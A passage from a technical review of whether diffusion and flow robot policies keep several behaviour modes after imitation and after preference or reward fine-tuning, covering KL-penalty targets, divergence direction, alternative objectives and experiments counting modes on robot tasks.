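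Their simulated navigation tasks show the trade-off. On tasks with two and four modes, the flow policy's L/Δ was about 8 and 18, and it succeeded in at least 99% of runs. On two tasks with 16 modes, L/Δ was 2.6 and 1.7. The policy still reached at least 15 of the 16 modes in each, but about half of the noise between modes led to invalid paths, and success fell to 47% and 41%.

### How many modes the demonstrations contain

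A policy can copy only the modes in its demonstrations, and the standard simulated tasks seem to contain few. Datres and colleagues estimated the number by grouping similar observations, clustering the action sequences that followed and counting each cluster with at least 2.5% of the total. On their own navigation tasks, which had 2, 4, 16 and 16 modes, the method gave 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. With sequences of 30 actions, it gave averages of 1.01 for Push-T, 1.03 for LIBERO, 1.07 for Meta-World, 1.16 for a block-pushing task and 1.23 for a simulated kitchen. Researchers had used most of these tasks to show how well their policies handled multimodal demonstrations. The surgical grasping task, which Datres and colleagues designed to have two modes, gave 2.27.

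These estimates are averages over all recorded states, so they can obscure a few real choices. The demonstrations for the block-pushing task came from a program that picked the first block and its target at random, so that task has more than one mode at the start. Once the robot is halfway to the red block, however, only one continuation makes sense. A task with two modes in a tenth of its states and one mode in the rest would average 1.1. The estimates are good evidence that choices are rare in these tasks, but they do not show that there are none.

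### Success without several modes

Diffusion and flow policies often perform better than older regression policies, but this may not be because they have several modes. Pan and colleagues compared flow and regression policies on 28 benchmarks, giving both the same network designs, which earlier comparisons had often failed to do. Flow then led by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks. Those tasks needed precision, such as inserting a part, and were not the ones usually considered multimodal.

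They also replaced the flow policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples. If half of the samples went left and half went right, averaging them would again send the policy into the obstacle. Success fell only slightly, from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% in the kitchen and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task.

To find out what does help, Pan and colleagues built a much simpler two-step policy. The first step estimates the action from the observation, and the second takes 0.9 times that estimate and corrects it. Both steps are trained to predict the demonstrated action, with noise added to the second step's input. After training, the policy uses no noise, so it always gives the same action for the same observation and cannot have two modes. It performed about as well as flow. A version with the noise but without the second step did no better than regression, and a version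 with the second step but without the noise did worse. Pan and colleagues therefore attribute the success of flow policies to the combination of several supervised computation steps and noise during training.

One of Pan and colleagues' tests is less decisive than the others. They replaced the human demonstrations with ones from a deterministic policy, which removes any multimodality from the data. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, so multimodality cannot be the whole explanation for its lead. But the scores with human demonstrations were 78% and 58%, so the lead shrank by more than half when the demonstrations were replaced. Pan and colleagues accept that some hidden multimodality may play a part.

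Their kitchen experiment shows that counting a policy's behaviours can make it look multimodal when it isn't. The demonstrators had completed the tasks in many different orders. Over 1,000 rollouts, the regression policy varied its order about as much as the flow policy did, although it has only one action for each observation. It had learned to switch between orders in response to small differences in what it observed.

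### One recorded action for each observation

Pan and colleagues suggest that policies end up with one mode because the data are sparse. A robot's observations have so many dimensions that the demonstrations rarely contain two different actions for nearly the same observation. The data are then equally consistent with a demonstrator who chooses freely between left and right and with one who always goes left from one position and always goes right from a slightly different one.

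Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, tested this by recording several actions for the same observation. They began with an artificial task in which every observation has four equally common modes. They trained each diffusion policy on 1,000 examples, using either 1,000 observations with one action each, 100 observations with ten actions each, or ten observations with 100 actions each. On the training observations, the entropy over modes was 0 with one action per observation and 1 with 100. The policy trained on one action per observation found hardly any more modes in 100 samples than in ten.

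All three policies had largely memorised their training actions, but with 100 actions per observation the memorised set contained all four modes. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) describes the same tendency in robot policies, which kept outputting action sequences from their training data even when the camera image showed a cat or a dog. When Chew Chia and colleagues increased the number of examples to 100,000, however, the policy with one action per observation matched the other two. They leave open whether the largest robot models, which learn from far more data, have passed that point.

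They also tried the method on a simulated robot that unloads four boxes from a truck. At a random tenth of the moments in each demonstration, they had the demonstrator, a planning program, produce ten separate plans from that state. In one example with four possible grasps, ten samples from the resulting policy included three of them, whereas ten samples from an ordinary policy all used the same one. Both policies had the same number of training examples, but collecting the data for the new method took about 30 times as much computing. The method also requires either a way to return to the same state or a demonstrator that can plan without moving anything, which makes it awkward for people teaching a real robot by hand.

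Sparse data cannot explain every case in which a policy keeps to one mode. In the Push-T experiment, Zhang and colleagues' exact calculation drew on at least 174 expert sequences for a single observation, yet the trained policies still kept to one direction. Randomly pairing actions with noise does not always prevent a policy from learning several modes either, because Chew Chia and colleagues did this and obtained four equally common modes. Neither group tested the other's explanation. Both explanations may hold for different policies, depending on the task, the network and the amount of training.

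### What to measure before fine-tuning

The first premise is therefore true of some cloned policies and false of others, and neither the type of policy nor the variety in its demonstrations is enough to tell which. Anyone who claims that fine-tuning erased a mode must first show that the reference policy had it, most directly by running that policy many times from the same situation and counting how often it uses each mode. If one of the eight single-direction Push-T policies still turned the block only clockwise after preference fine-tuning, the fine-tuning would have removed no mode that those 50 rollouts could detect.

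Modes have to be counted separately for each trained policy. If five policies always go left and five always go right, their combined rollouts are split evenly, so the group looks multimodal even though each policy has only one mode. If one policy were fine-tuned and then compared with the whole group, it would seem to have lost half its modes.

The amount of imitation training matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary diffusion policies concentrated more on their most common modes as training went on. When the researchers started to match noise at epoch 100 (after 100 passes through the data) rather than at epoch 50, the most common direction's share on Push-T was 77% instead of 65%. Some fine-tuning methods continue to train on demonstrations, so a fair test needs a second copy of the reference policy that gets the same extra training without the preferences. If a mode disappears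 from both the fine-tuned policy and this copy, the preferences did not cause the loss.

Some reference policies do have several modes before fine-tuning. One is the policy that Longhini and colleagues fine-tuned, which had 24 routes.

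## The distribution that a preference objective asks for

The second premise is that when a reference policy has several modes, preference fine-tuning concentrates nearly all of the probability on one of them. Part of this premise can be checked without an experiment, because the usual objective, average reward minus a KL penalty, has exactly one best policy, and a short calculation gives the probability of each mode under it. This best policy is the target distribution, which perfect training would produce. If the target puts nearly all of its probability on one mode, more data and better optimisation will not restore the others.

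### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let r(y) be the reward for an output y, π_ref(y) its probability under the reference policy and π(y) its probability under the new policy. Training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Now define another distribution, which multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If this expression replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel. What remains, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also sets out, is

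β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the new policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. DPO is derived from the same solution, so it has the same target as the longer procedure if both fit the preferences exactly.

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

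GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base their analysis in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this ratio. The relative probability of two outputs depends only on how likely each was before training, the gap between their rewards, and β. The same holds for whole modes if every output within a mode receives the same reward.

### Three cases

Suppose that the reference policy passes an obstacle on the left and on the right equally often, and that judgements mildly favour the left, 60% to 40%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, so the target's ratio of left to right is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 this gives a 60/40 split, the same as the judgements. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the split becomes 98.3/1.7. At β = 0.01 the robot would go right about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ rollouts.

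Slocum and colleagues prove the general form of this result. If a share p of judgements favours an output over its only rival, the output's probability under the target is proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β). They put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. With β = 0.1, an 80/20 preference produces a policy that picks the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

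Suppose both routes earn the same reward and the reference policy goes left in 90% of rollouts. The exponential factor is 1 whatever the value of β, so the target is still 90/10. A weaker penalty does not make the rarer route more likely, because there is no reward gap to magnify. For an even split, the right-hand route would need a reward advantage of β log 9, which is 0.22 at β = 0.1.

Suppose that both routes always succeed, the left in 40 steps and the right in 50, and that the reference policy uses them equally. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward by a discount factor for every step that passes before it arrives. With a discount of 0.99, the left-hand route is worth 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.669 and the right-hand one 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605. At β = 0.01, this gap of 0.064 makes the left-hand route about 600 times as probable as the right-hand one. Even a 40-step route would be about twice as probable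 as a 41-step route. The developer may have chosen the discount only to make training stable, without any view on whether ten steps matter.

### What the formula implies

If the reference policy gives a mode a nonzero probability, so does the target. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and conclude that the objective produces mode collapse by design. The two papers differ only in what they count as collapse. A route with a probability of 10⁻¹⁷ is still possible, but in practice no robot will ever take it without some intervention. Even the slower route in the 40-and-50-step case has an 18% chance of being absent from an evaluation of 1,024 rollouts.

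Whether a mode survives depends on the size of the reward gap relative to β, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the target as dividing β by ten. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common value, makes the higher-reward output more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Reward models are rarely accurate enough to justify such a ratio. If a model wrongly scores one of two equally good outputs 0.1 higher, the error multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 22,000 at β = 0.01. The gap can also come from something the developer never meant to reward, such as annotators' preference for familiar text.

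Equal average rewards do not guarantee an equal split either. Suppose the reference policy goes left and right equally often. Every right-hand rollout earns 0.9, while half of the left-hand rollouts earn 1.0 and half earn 0.8, depending on how the policy steers. Both routes average 0.9, but the target distribution weights each route by its average value of exp(r/β), which at low β depends almost entirely on the route's highest-reward rollouts. At β = 0.1 the left-hand route gets 61% of the probability, and at β = 0.01 it is 11,000 times as probable as the right-hand route.

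When one output has a higher reward and another has a higher reference probability, β determines which is more probable in the target distribution. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues gave one peak a reward of 0.75 and another a reward of 1.0, and made the lower-reward peak about 6.7 times as probable under the reference policy. Under the formula, the two peaks are equally probable at β = 0.132, and the trained policies switched from the lower-reward peak to the higher-reward one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In the exact target, the lower-reward peak has 56% of the pair's probability at β = 0.15, 35% at 0.10, and about one part in ten billion at 0.01. A developer could therefore balance two unequal modes by tuning β, but the range that works is narrow, and a third mode would usually need a different value.

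This also explains why researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty preserves or destroys variety. Without the penalty, the optimal policy gives no probability to any output that scores even slightly below the best. Rafailov and colleagues are right that the penalty preserves variety compared with that policy. Slocum and colleagues instead compare the penalised policy with people's judgements, and find that a β well below 1 exaggerates every majority. A larger β would reduce the exaggeration but also hold the policy closer to the reference, including its clumsy behaviour.

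Even β = 1 reproduces people's judgements only if the reference policy is balanced. If the reference policy goes left in 90% of rollouts but 60% of judgements favour the right, the target ratio of left to right at β = 1 is (0.9 × 0.4) to (0.1 × 0.6), so the trained policy would still go left six times out of seven. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace such distortions to the KL penalty. They use the term preference collapse for the extreme form, in which a model practically ignores a minority's preferences. Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a regulariser related to entropy, so that a model's output probabilities match the preference probabilities implied by the reward model.

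### Where real training departs from the target

Real training never reaches the optimum. Developers usually stop after a fixed number of steps, when a policy with a 98.3/1.7 target may have moved only part of the way there. Stopping early therefore leaves more probability on the losing mode, but it also gives up some of the improvement the developer wanted.

The 60/40 calculation assumed enough judgements to measure the preference accurately. With only five comparisons, there is an 8% chance that all five favour the left. The best-fitting reward gap is then infinite, and the optimal policy always goes left, whatever the value of β. DPO has the same problem, because its loss on these comparisons keeps falling as the policy favours the left more strongly. In practice, only early stopping or the limits of the network keep the right-hand route from disappearing.

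A very narrow reference policy causes a different problem. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment that reduced the spread of a reference policy's actions while keeping its average action fixed. The policy's performance was set at 60% of the best possible. As the spread approached zero, the KL penalty and the training gradients exploded, and performance stalled or collapsed. For a bell curve, moving the centre by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5β if the standard deviation is 0.1, but 50β if it is 0.01. A cloned robot policy that has become almost deterministic may therefore be hard to improve under a strong penalty.

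Training can also favour one of two equally good outcomes when the target distribution does not. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave the same reward for either number in the right format. By their formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should have stayed the same. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Unless the model already gave that answer nearly every time, training narrowed its answers more than the objective required.

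Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They consider a policy that chooses directly between outcomes, and that training improves by small steps in the direction that raises average reward fastest. If outcome i has probability p_i and advantage a_i (its reward minus the current average reward), they prove that

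rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability, because the policy learns more from what it does more often. Suppose a policy goes left in 50% of rollouts, goes right in 30% and crashes in 20%, with a reward of 1 for either route and 0 for a crash. The average reward is 0.8, so both routes have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying by probability gives 0.10 for left and 0.06 for right, so the policy increasingly favours left although both routes earn the same reward. Under the equation, the policy goes left in 78% of rollouts and right in 21% by the time crashes have fallen to 1%. When crashes have fallen to 0.1%, the split is 90/10.

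Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable whenever training maximises expected return, even between outcomes with equal rewards, but their equation supports a weaker claim. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy does not change. It drifts between equally good outcomes only when a worse outcome is also possible, and the drift slows as that outcome becomes rare. Maximising expected return also does not cause the drift by itself. Huang and colleagues' ideal training step raises average reward too, yet it would keep the successful rollouts at 62.5% left and 37.5% right. The drift comes from plain gradient steps on the scores that a network assigns to its options. A KL penalty opposes the drift, but the theorem does not include one.

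The effect shows up in practice. In one of Sinha and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a grid could reach either of two goals with equal rewards. There were 35 paths to one goal and seven to the other, so an agent that used all 42 equally would have reached the first goal 83% of the time. They trained the agent with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of outputs and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Although they added a bonus for randomness, nearly all of the agent's rollouts ended at the goal with 35 paths. The agent had found both goals early in training, so this was not caused by a failure to explore.

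A policy can keep losing variety even after it stops making mistakes. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model to find paths through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, its paths became less varied throughout training, including after it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. They show that when a correct path earns a reward of 1 and any other path earns 0, training amounts to imitating the model's own correct answers. Once every answer is correct, the model is copying its own outputs, and the sampling error that Huang and colleagues described can still reduce their variety. Adding a KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy.

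### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

A common explanation for lost variety is that preference training uses reverse rather than forward KL divergence. For a policy π and a target G, the reverse divergence KL(π ‖ G) averages over the policy's outputs, while the forward divergence KL(G ‖ π) averages over the target's. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), forward KL penalises a policy for missing any part of the target, so the policy tends to cover every mode, whereas reverse KL penalises it only for the outputs it produces, so it can concentrate on one mode and miss the rest.

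*TMPO* (2026) applies this argument to diffusion models but goes further, wrongly saying that a policy can collapse to one mode "without penalty" under reverse KL. A missing mode adds nothing to the sum, but its probability has to move to the remaining mode, which raises the divergence. If the target is an even split between left and right and the policy always goes left, the reverse divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The forward divergence is infinite, so forward KL does penalise a missing mode far more heavily.

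GX-Chen and colleagues accept the usual account for policies that are too simple to match their target. Suppose a single bell curve has to represent a target with peaks at −1 (left) and +1 (right). The best curve under reverse KL sits on one peak, while the best curve under forward KL stretches over both and is centred at 0, where the obstacle is. But a large neural network can represent several peaks, and then either divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals the target, including both peaks.

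Their other objection concerns what the penalty measures. The KL penalty in preference training compares the policy with the reference policy, not with the target. Reversing it therefore changes the target itself. With the forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy becomes

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. They also prove that training on this objective does not generally follow the gradient of a forward divergence to any fixed target, so the usual intuition about covering modes has nothing to attach to. To follow such a gradient, a developer would have to train on samples from the target, which are not available. Methods that generate many outputs, keep the best and imitate them come closer to doing so.

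For the 60/40 preference and an evenly split reference policy, the two formulas give these targets:

| β | Reverse KL penalty (usual): left / right | Forward KL penalty: left / right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| 0.1 | 98.3 / 1.7 | 89 / 11 |
| 0.01 | right about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ | 98.8 / 1.2 |

Neither penalty keeps the two routes close to balance at the usual values of β. When rewards are equal, both leave a 90/10 reference at 90/10. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' main claim that coverage depends mostly on β, the rewards and the reference policy. The direction of the penalty still matters for the route with the lower reward. As β falls, that route's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty, but exponentially under the reverse penalty. A route with a probability of 1.2% would turn up within a few hundred rollouts.

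Experiments with language models are consistent with this. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse penalty worked better than the forward one for mathematical reasoning on a small Qwen model, and suggests that the forward penalty kept more entropy than was useful. Some developers want less variety. For example, *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) modifies DPO to seek modes more strongly, in the hope of better performance.

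Some researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence that training minimises rather than to the target. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises a reverse KL to its target, which makes models concentrate on some high-probability parts of the target and neglect others. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) likewise calls this choice a neglected key to reducing diversity collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues agree that the usual training follows a reverse-KL gradient. The disagreement is about whether real policies get close enough to the optimum for the direction of the KL to stop mattering. Comparing a trained policy with its calculated target could separate the two explanations. If the target is 60/40 and the policy ends at 95/5, the optimisation is at fault, but if the target is already 98.3/1.7,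 even a perfect optimiser would suppress the right-hand route.

### Objectives with a different target

If the target distribution is the problem, developers can change it. Three proposals do this in different ways, and each depends on an assumption about which outputs are equally good.

Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two quantities. One is the policy's entropy, taken here over individual outputs rather than modes. The other is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy produces outputs that the reference policy finds improbable. The usual objective gives both the same weight, β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α, and maximises

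average reward + α × entropy of π − β × cross-entropy of π with π_ref

The target distribution becomes proportional to π_ref^(β/α) × exp(r/α). The reward is now divided by α, so a developer can keep β small without magnifying differences in reward. If α = 1 and the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, a 60/40 preference between them produces a 60/40 split in the target.

They trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models with DPO and with their own method. For all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature. On the hardest problems in a set of grade-school mathematics, their method needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved with 128, but DPO did best on the easy and medium problems.

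Quality fell as α rose, and the best results came from values between the usual setting and α = 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest noisy judgements as one reason. Raters disagreed in 37% of cases in one of their datasets, and much of that disagreement is probably error. The method is designed to reproduce splits in the judgements, so at α = 1 it would also reproduce raters' mistakes. Another possible reason follows from the formula. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the target raises reference probabilities to the power 0.1, so a garbled sentence a millionth as probable as a good one gets a quarter of its weight, unless the reward model gives it a lower score.

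GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. In mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), the developer sets a threshold τ, and every output whose reward reaches it counts as good. Within each batch, the good output that is most probable under the reference policy becomes the anchor, z. Every good output y then receives the reward

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

and the rest keep their original rewards. The rarer a good output was under the reference policy, the larger its bonus. If left and right both earn 1, the reference is 90/10 and β is 0.1, the right-hand route's reward rises to 1.22. That is exactly enough to make the target 50/50.

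In the task of choosing between 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers almost equally often and still used the correct format. Results on less artificial tasks were more mixed. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model on creative questions, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.1 with MARA and the usual penalty and 4.6 with MARA and the forward penalty, compared with 3.9 or 4.0 with two standard methods. MARA also scored higher on a reward model not used in training. However, on a measure based on meaning, its answers were no more varied than those of the standard methods, and less varied than the original model's. In each of two searches for drug-like molecules, MARA raised the number of good molecules by about 4% at the lower of two quality thresholds.

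MARA treats everything above the threshold τ as equally good, so the result depends heavily on τ. For the routes worth 0.669 and 0.605, a threshold of 0.60 gives an even split, while a threshold of 0.65 gives the slower route no bonus. MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual outputs rather than modes, so if 35 paths reach one goal and seven reach another, and all 42 count as good, the easier goal still gets 83% of the probability. If the reward model overrates a strange output that the reference policy almost never produced, MARA makes that output as probable as the best ones.

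Sinha and colleagues' remedy is inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability. This cancels the factor that gave common outcomes larger updates. Training then converges to a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. If two outcomes have equal rewards, the more common one loses probability relative to the other until they are equally likely. In practice, the method estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in the current group of samples, and limits the scaling so that a rare outcome does not receive an extremely large reward.

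They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known, finite set of valid answers, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The share of valid answers the model found rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% on a causal-reasoning task, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing block structures, and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. These gains are much larger than MARA's, though on different tasks. The causal result depended on the settings. Groups of four samples gave only 18%, and doubling the group size from 16 to 32 with the same limit on scaling cut the figure from 44% to 26%.

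The results on molecules are less convincing. On one task, inverse probability scaling found 1,478 good molecules within 5,000 evaluations, while the standard method, REINVENT, found one. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and quality threshold, it found its first 100 good molecules after about 1,400 evaluations. The two set-ups must have differed in some important way, so part of the advantage may come from a weak baseline.

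Inverse probability scaling assumes that the ratio between two rewards is meaningful. That holds for success rates, which have a natural zero, but not for rewards learned from comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between rewards. For the 60/40 preference, rewards of 1.405 and 1 fit the judgements as well as 0.405 and 0, but the method would turn the first pair into a 58/42 split and the second into 100/0. Someone must also decide in advance which rollouts have the same outcome, because the method has to count the rollouts for each outcome.

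The table shows each method's ideal target for the three cases, with β = 0.1. The reference policy is evenly split except in the middle column.

| Method | 60/40 preference | Equal rewards, 90/10 reference | 40 steps or 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty | 98.3 / 1.7 | 90 / 10 | 65 / 35 |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 60 / 40 | 55 / 45 | 52 / 48 |
| MARA, both routes above the threshold | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
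| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | depends on the zero point | 50 / 50 | 53 / 47 |

The best row depends on what the developer believes caused the 60/40 split. If it reflects two groups of users with different needs, 60/40 is a sensible target. If the raters were guessing, an even split loses nothing. If the right-hand route is slightly more dangerous and most raters noticed, the 98.3/1.7 split from the usual penalty may be the best of the four.

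A developer who knows the right proportions can specify them directly. *MaD-RL* (2026) rewards a language model for matching a known target distribution, and measures the model's current distribution by counting its outputs. A hospital could, in principle, require gentle handovers in 90% of cases and fast ones in the rest.

MARA, inverse probability scaling and *MaD-RL* all train the policy on its own outputs, so none of them can bring back a route that has become too rare to appear in any batch.

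## What reward fine-tuning did to the modes of robot policies

The most detailed evidence on robots comes from Longhini and colleagues, who counted the modes of diffusion policies before and after reward fine-tuning. Their experiments used task rewards rather than human comparisons, so any conclusion about human preferences is an inference.

### Five tasks and four fine-tuning methods

In the Reach task, a robot arm goes around either side of an obstacle to touch a sphere. In Lift, it grips a peg by its red or blue side and stands it upright. In Avoid, it crosses a table by any of 24 routes between obstacles. A motion planner supplied 1,000 demonstrations for each of these three tasks. In a locomotion task, a four-legged robot called ANYmal walks to any one of four goals. In Franka Kitchen, an arm completes three of four jobs, involving a microwave, a kettle, a burner and a light switch,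 in any of 24 orders.

The fine-tuning methods differ in what they change, and DPPO (*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*; Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) changes the policy's own weights. It treats each denoising step as a small decision with a known probability, so that reinforcement learning can make the steps that led to high rewards more likely. Its objective limits how far a single update can move the policy from the version that collected the latest rollouts, but has no penalty for the total distance from the original policy, so many small updates can add up to a large change. Longhini and colleagues tested one version that trains two denoising steps and another that trains ten.

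Residual correction keeps the original policy frozen and trains a small second network to adjust its actions. *Policy Decorator* (2024) trains this second network on the task's success signal. Longhini and colleagues also capped the size of the correction, which keeps the robot's actions fairly close to those the original policy proposed.

Noise steering also leaves the policy frozen, but trains a second network to choose the policy's starting noise. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, called DSRL, in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*. In some real-robot tests, it raised the success rate from 20% to 90% within 50 episodes. None of these methods has an explicit mechanism for preserving modes.

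The table gives total success, then the number of modes in which the policy succeeded at least 80% of the time. The figures are averages over three training runs, so some mode counts are fractions.

| Task (possible modes) | Before | Residual correction | Noise steering | DPPO, 2 steps | DPPO, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (2) | 32%; 0 | 100%; 2 | 98%; 2 | 93%; 2 | 99%; 2 |
| Lift (2) | 14%; 0 | 100%; 1 | 78%; 0.7 | 99%; 1 | 100%; 1 |
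| Avoid (24) | 94%; 20 | 98%; 1 | 100%; 2 | 100%; 6.3 | 100%; 1 |
| ANYmal (4) | 41%; 0 | 98%; 3.7 | 100%; 1 | 99%; 1.3 | 100%; 1.7 |
| Kitchen (24) | 0%; 0 | 100%; 1 | 99%; 1 | 56%; 0.7 | 100%; 1 |

### Reach, Lift and Avoid

Reward fine-tuning does not always remove modes. On Reach, all four methods made the arm reliable on both sides of the obstacle. The two-step version of DPPO used the sides unevenly, with an average entropy of 0.66, about what an 83/17 split would give, but this figure varied widely between runs. Longhini and colleagues think the randomness of a diffusion policy provided enough exploration for the policy to improve on both sides. They also call the task comparatively simple, because the robot commits to a side at the start and faces no further choice.

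In Lift, the residual correction and both versions of DPPO reached near-total success almost entirely by gripping the peg from one side. The original policy was unreliable on both sides, and most of its variety was among failed attempts, so it would be misleading to say that fine-tuning destroyed two working modes. In 1,000 rollouts, the original policy would have lifted the peg about 140 times, with at most 70 of those lifts from the less successful side. A user who needed that side would have found the policy nearly useless. Fine-tuning mainly lost the chance to turn a poor second grasp into a good one.

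Noise steering looks like the worst method for Lift in the table partly because of the 80% threshold. It used both sides almost equally and averaged 78% success across them, just below the threshold. The residual correction averaged 50%, because it scored 100% on one side and never used the other.

The results for Avoid are much stronger evidence of loss, because the original policy already worked. It succeeded in 94% of rollouts and solved 20 of the 24 routes. Fine-tuning raised its success rate by four to six percentage points but cut the number of routes it solved to between 1 and 6.3.

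Longhini and colleagues count a route as solved even if the policy takes it only once, provided that attempt succeeds, so the count does not show how often the policy uses each route. The original policy's entropy was 0.63, equivalent to about seven equally common routes, so it must have used many of its 20 routes rarely. After two-step DPPO, the entropy was 0.13, equivalent to about one and a half routes, so most of the 6.3 routes that DPPO still solved were rare.

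Longhini and colleagues suspect that the routes' different lengths caused the collapse in Avoid by biasing training towards shorter paths. They used a discount of 0.99 per step, which can make even a modest difference in length matter. The explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not rerun the task with equal rewards for every successful route.

Ren and colleagues' experiments with Avoid show why the definition of the reward matters. They trained policies on demonstrations with two routes, then gave a reward only when the robot reached the finish line by the topmost route. A policy that ends up with a single route has therefore learned what its developers wanted. Longhini and colleagues instead counted any route to the finish line as a success.

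### Equal rewards did not protect the modes

Differences in path length cannot explain every case. Longhini and colleagues also built a simple test in which a point moves from the centre of a plane to any of four equally distant goals with equal rewards. They rotated the rewarded goals around the centre, by 22.5° in one version and 45° in the other, so that the demonstrated paths no longer led straight to them and the policy needed fine-tuning.

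After the smaller rotation, the residual correction solved all four goals, noise steering solved one, and two-step DPPO solved an average of 2.3. After the larger rotation, the residual correction solved two and DPPO averaged 1.7, while noise steering failed in most rollouts. Fewer modes survived when the rewarded behaviour differed more from the demonstrations.

Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, found the same pattern in a similar test with four equal rewards. Noise steering collapsed to one goal immediately, and DPPO settled on a subset of the goals during training. In their version of Avoid, noise steering also ended up with a single dominant path. A second group's results make it less likely that the collapse came from a peculiarity of Longhini and colleagues' code.

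One possible cause is the feedback that Sinha and colleagues described, in which a policy learns more from the outcomes it produces more often. Neither group tested this explanation for its own results.

The ANYmal task has the same structure but a much more complicated body. Noise steering kept one of the four goals, the two versions of DPPO kept between one and two, and the residual correction kept an average of 3.7. However, the residual correction kept only one mode in Lift, Avoid and Kitchen, so the ANYmal result does not show that small corrections are generally safe.

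Longhini and colleagues also tested two standard exploration bonuses, adding each separately to noise steering in the ANYmal task. One was an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, and the other rewarded reaching unfamiliar states. With either bonus, the robot succeeded every time but still walked to only one goal, so the entropy over goals was zero.

A likely reason is that a policy can be random at each step while its whole rollouts vary little. Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that different noise values can produce the same action. A steering policy can therefore vary its noise, and collect the entropy bonus, without changing where the robot goes. Even varied actions may lead to the same place, because a walking robot can move its legs in many ways to reach one goal. Simsir and Oguz's measurements fit this account. In a task with a simulated hand and a pen, DPPO's actions stayed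 about as random as the original policy's, although its rollouts had converged on fewer goals in the four-goal test.

### A starting policy that had never succeeded

In Franka Kitchen, the gap between what the demonstrations showed and what the reward required was larger. The original policy sometimes completed one or two jobs but never three, so its success rate was zero. After fine-tuning, every successful rollout under all four methods completed the jobs in the same order: kettle, burner, light switch.

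The policy lost less than the figure of one mode out of 24 suggests, because 24 is the number of possible orders, most of which the original policy had never shown. Longhini and colleagues found three two-job sequences in its rollouts: kettle then burner, microwave then burner, and microwave then kettle. After fine-tuning, only kettle then burner remained, so the policy had lost two partial sequences that it could have extended into complete solutions, along with the ability to begin with the microwave.

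### Paying a policy to keep its modes distinct

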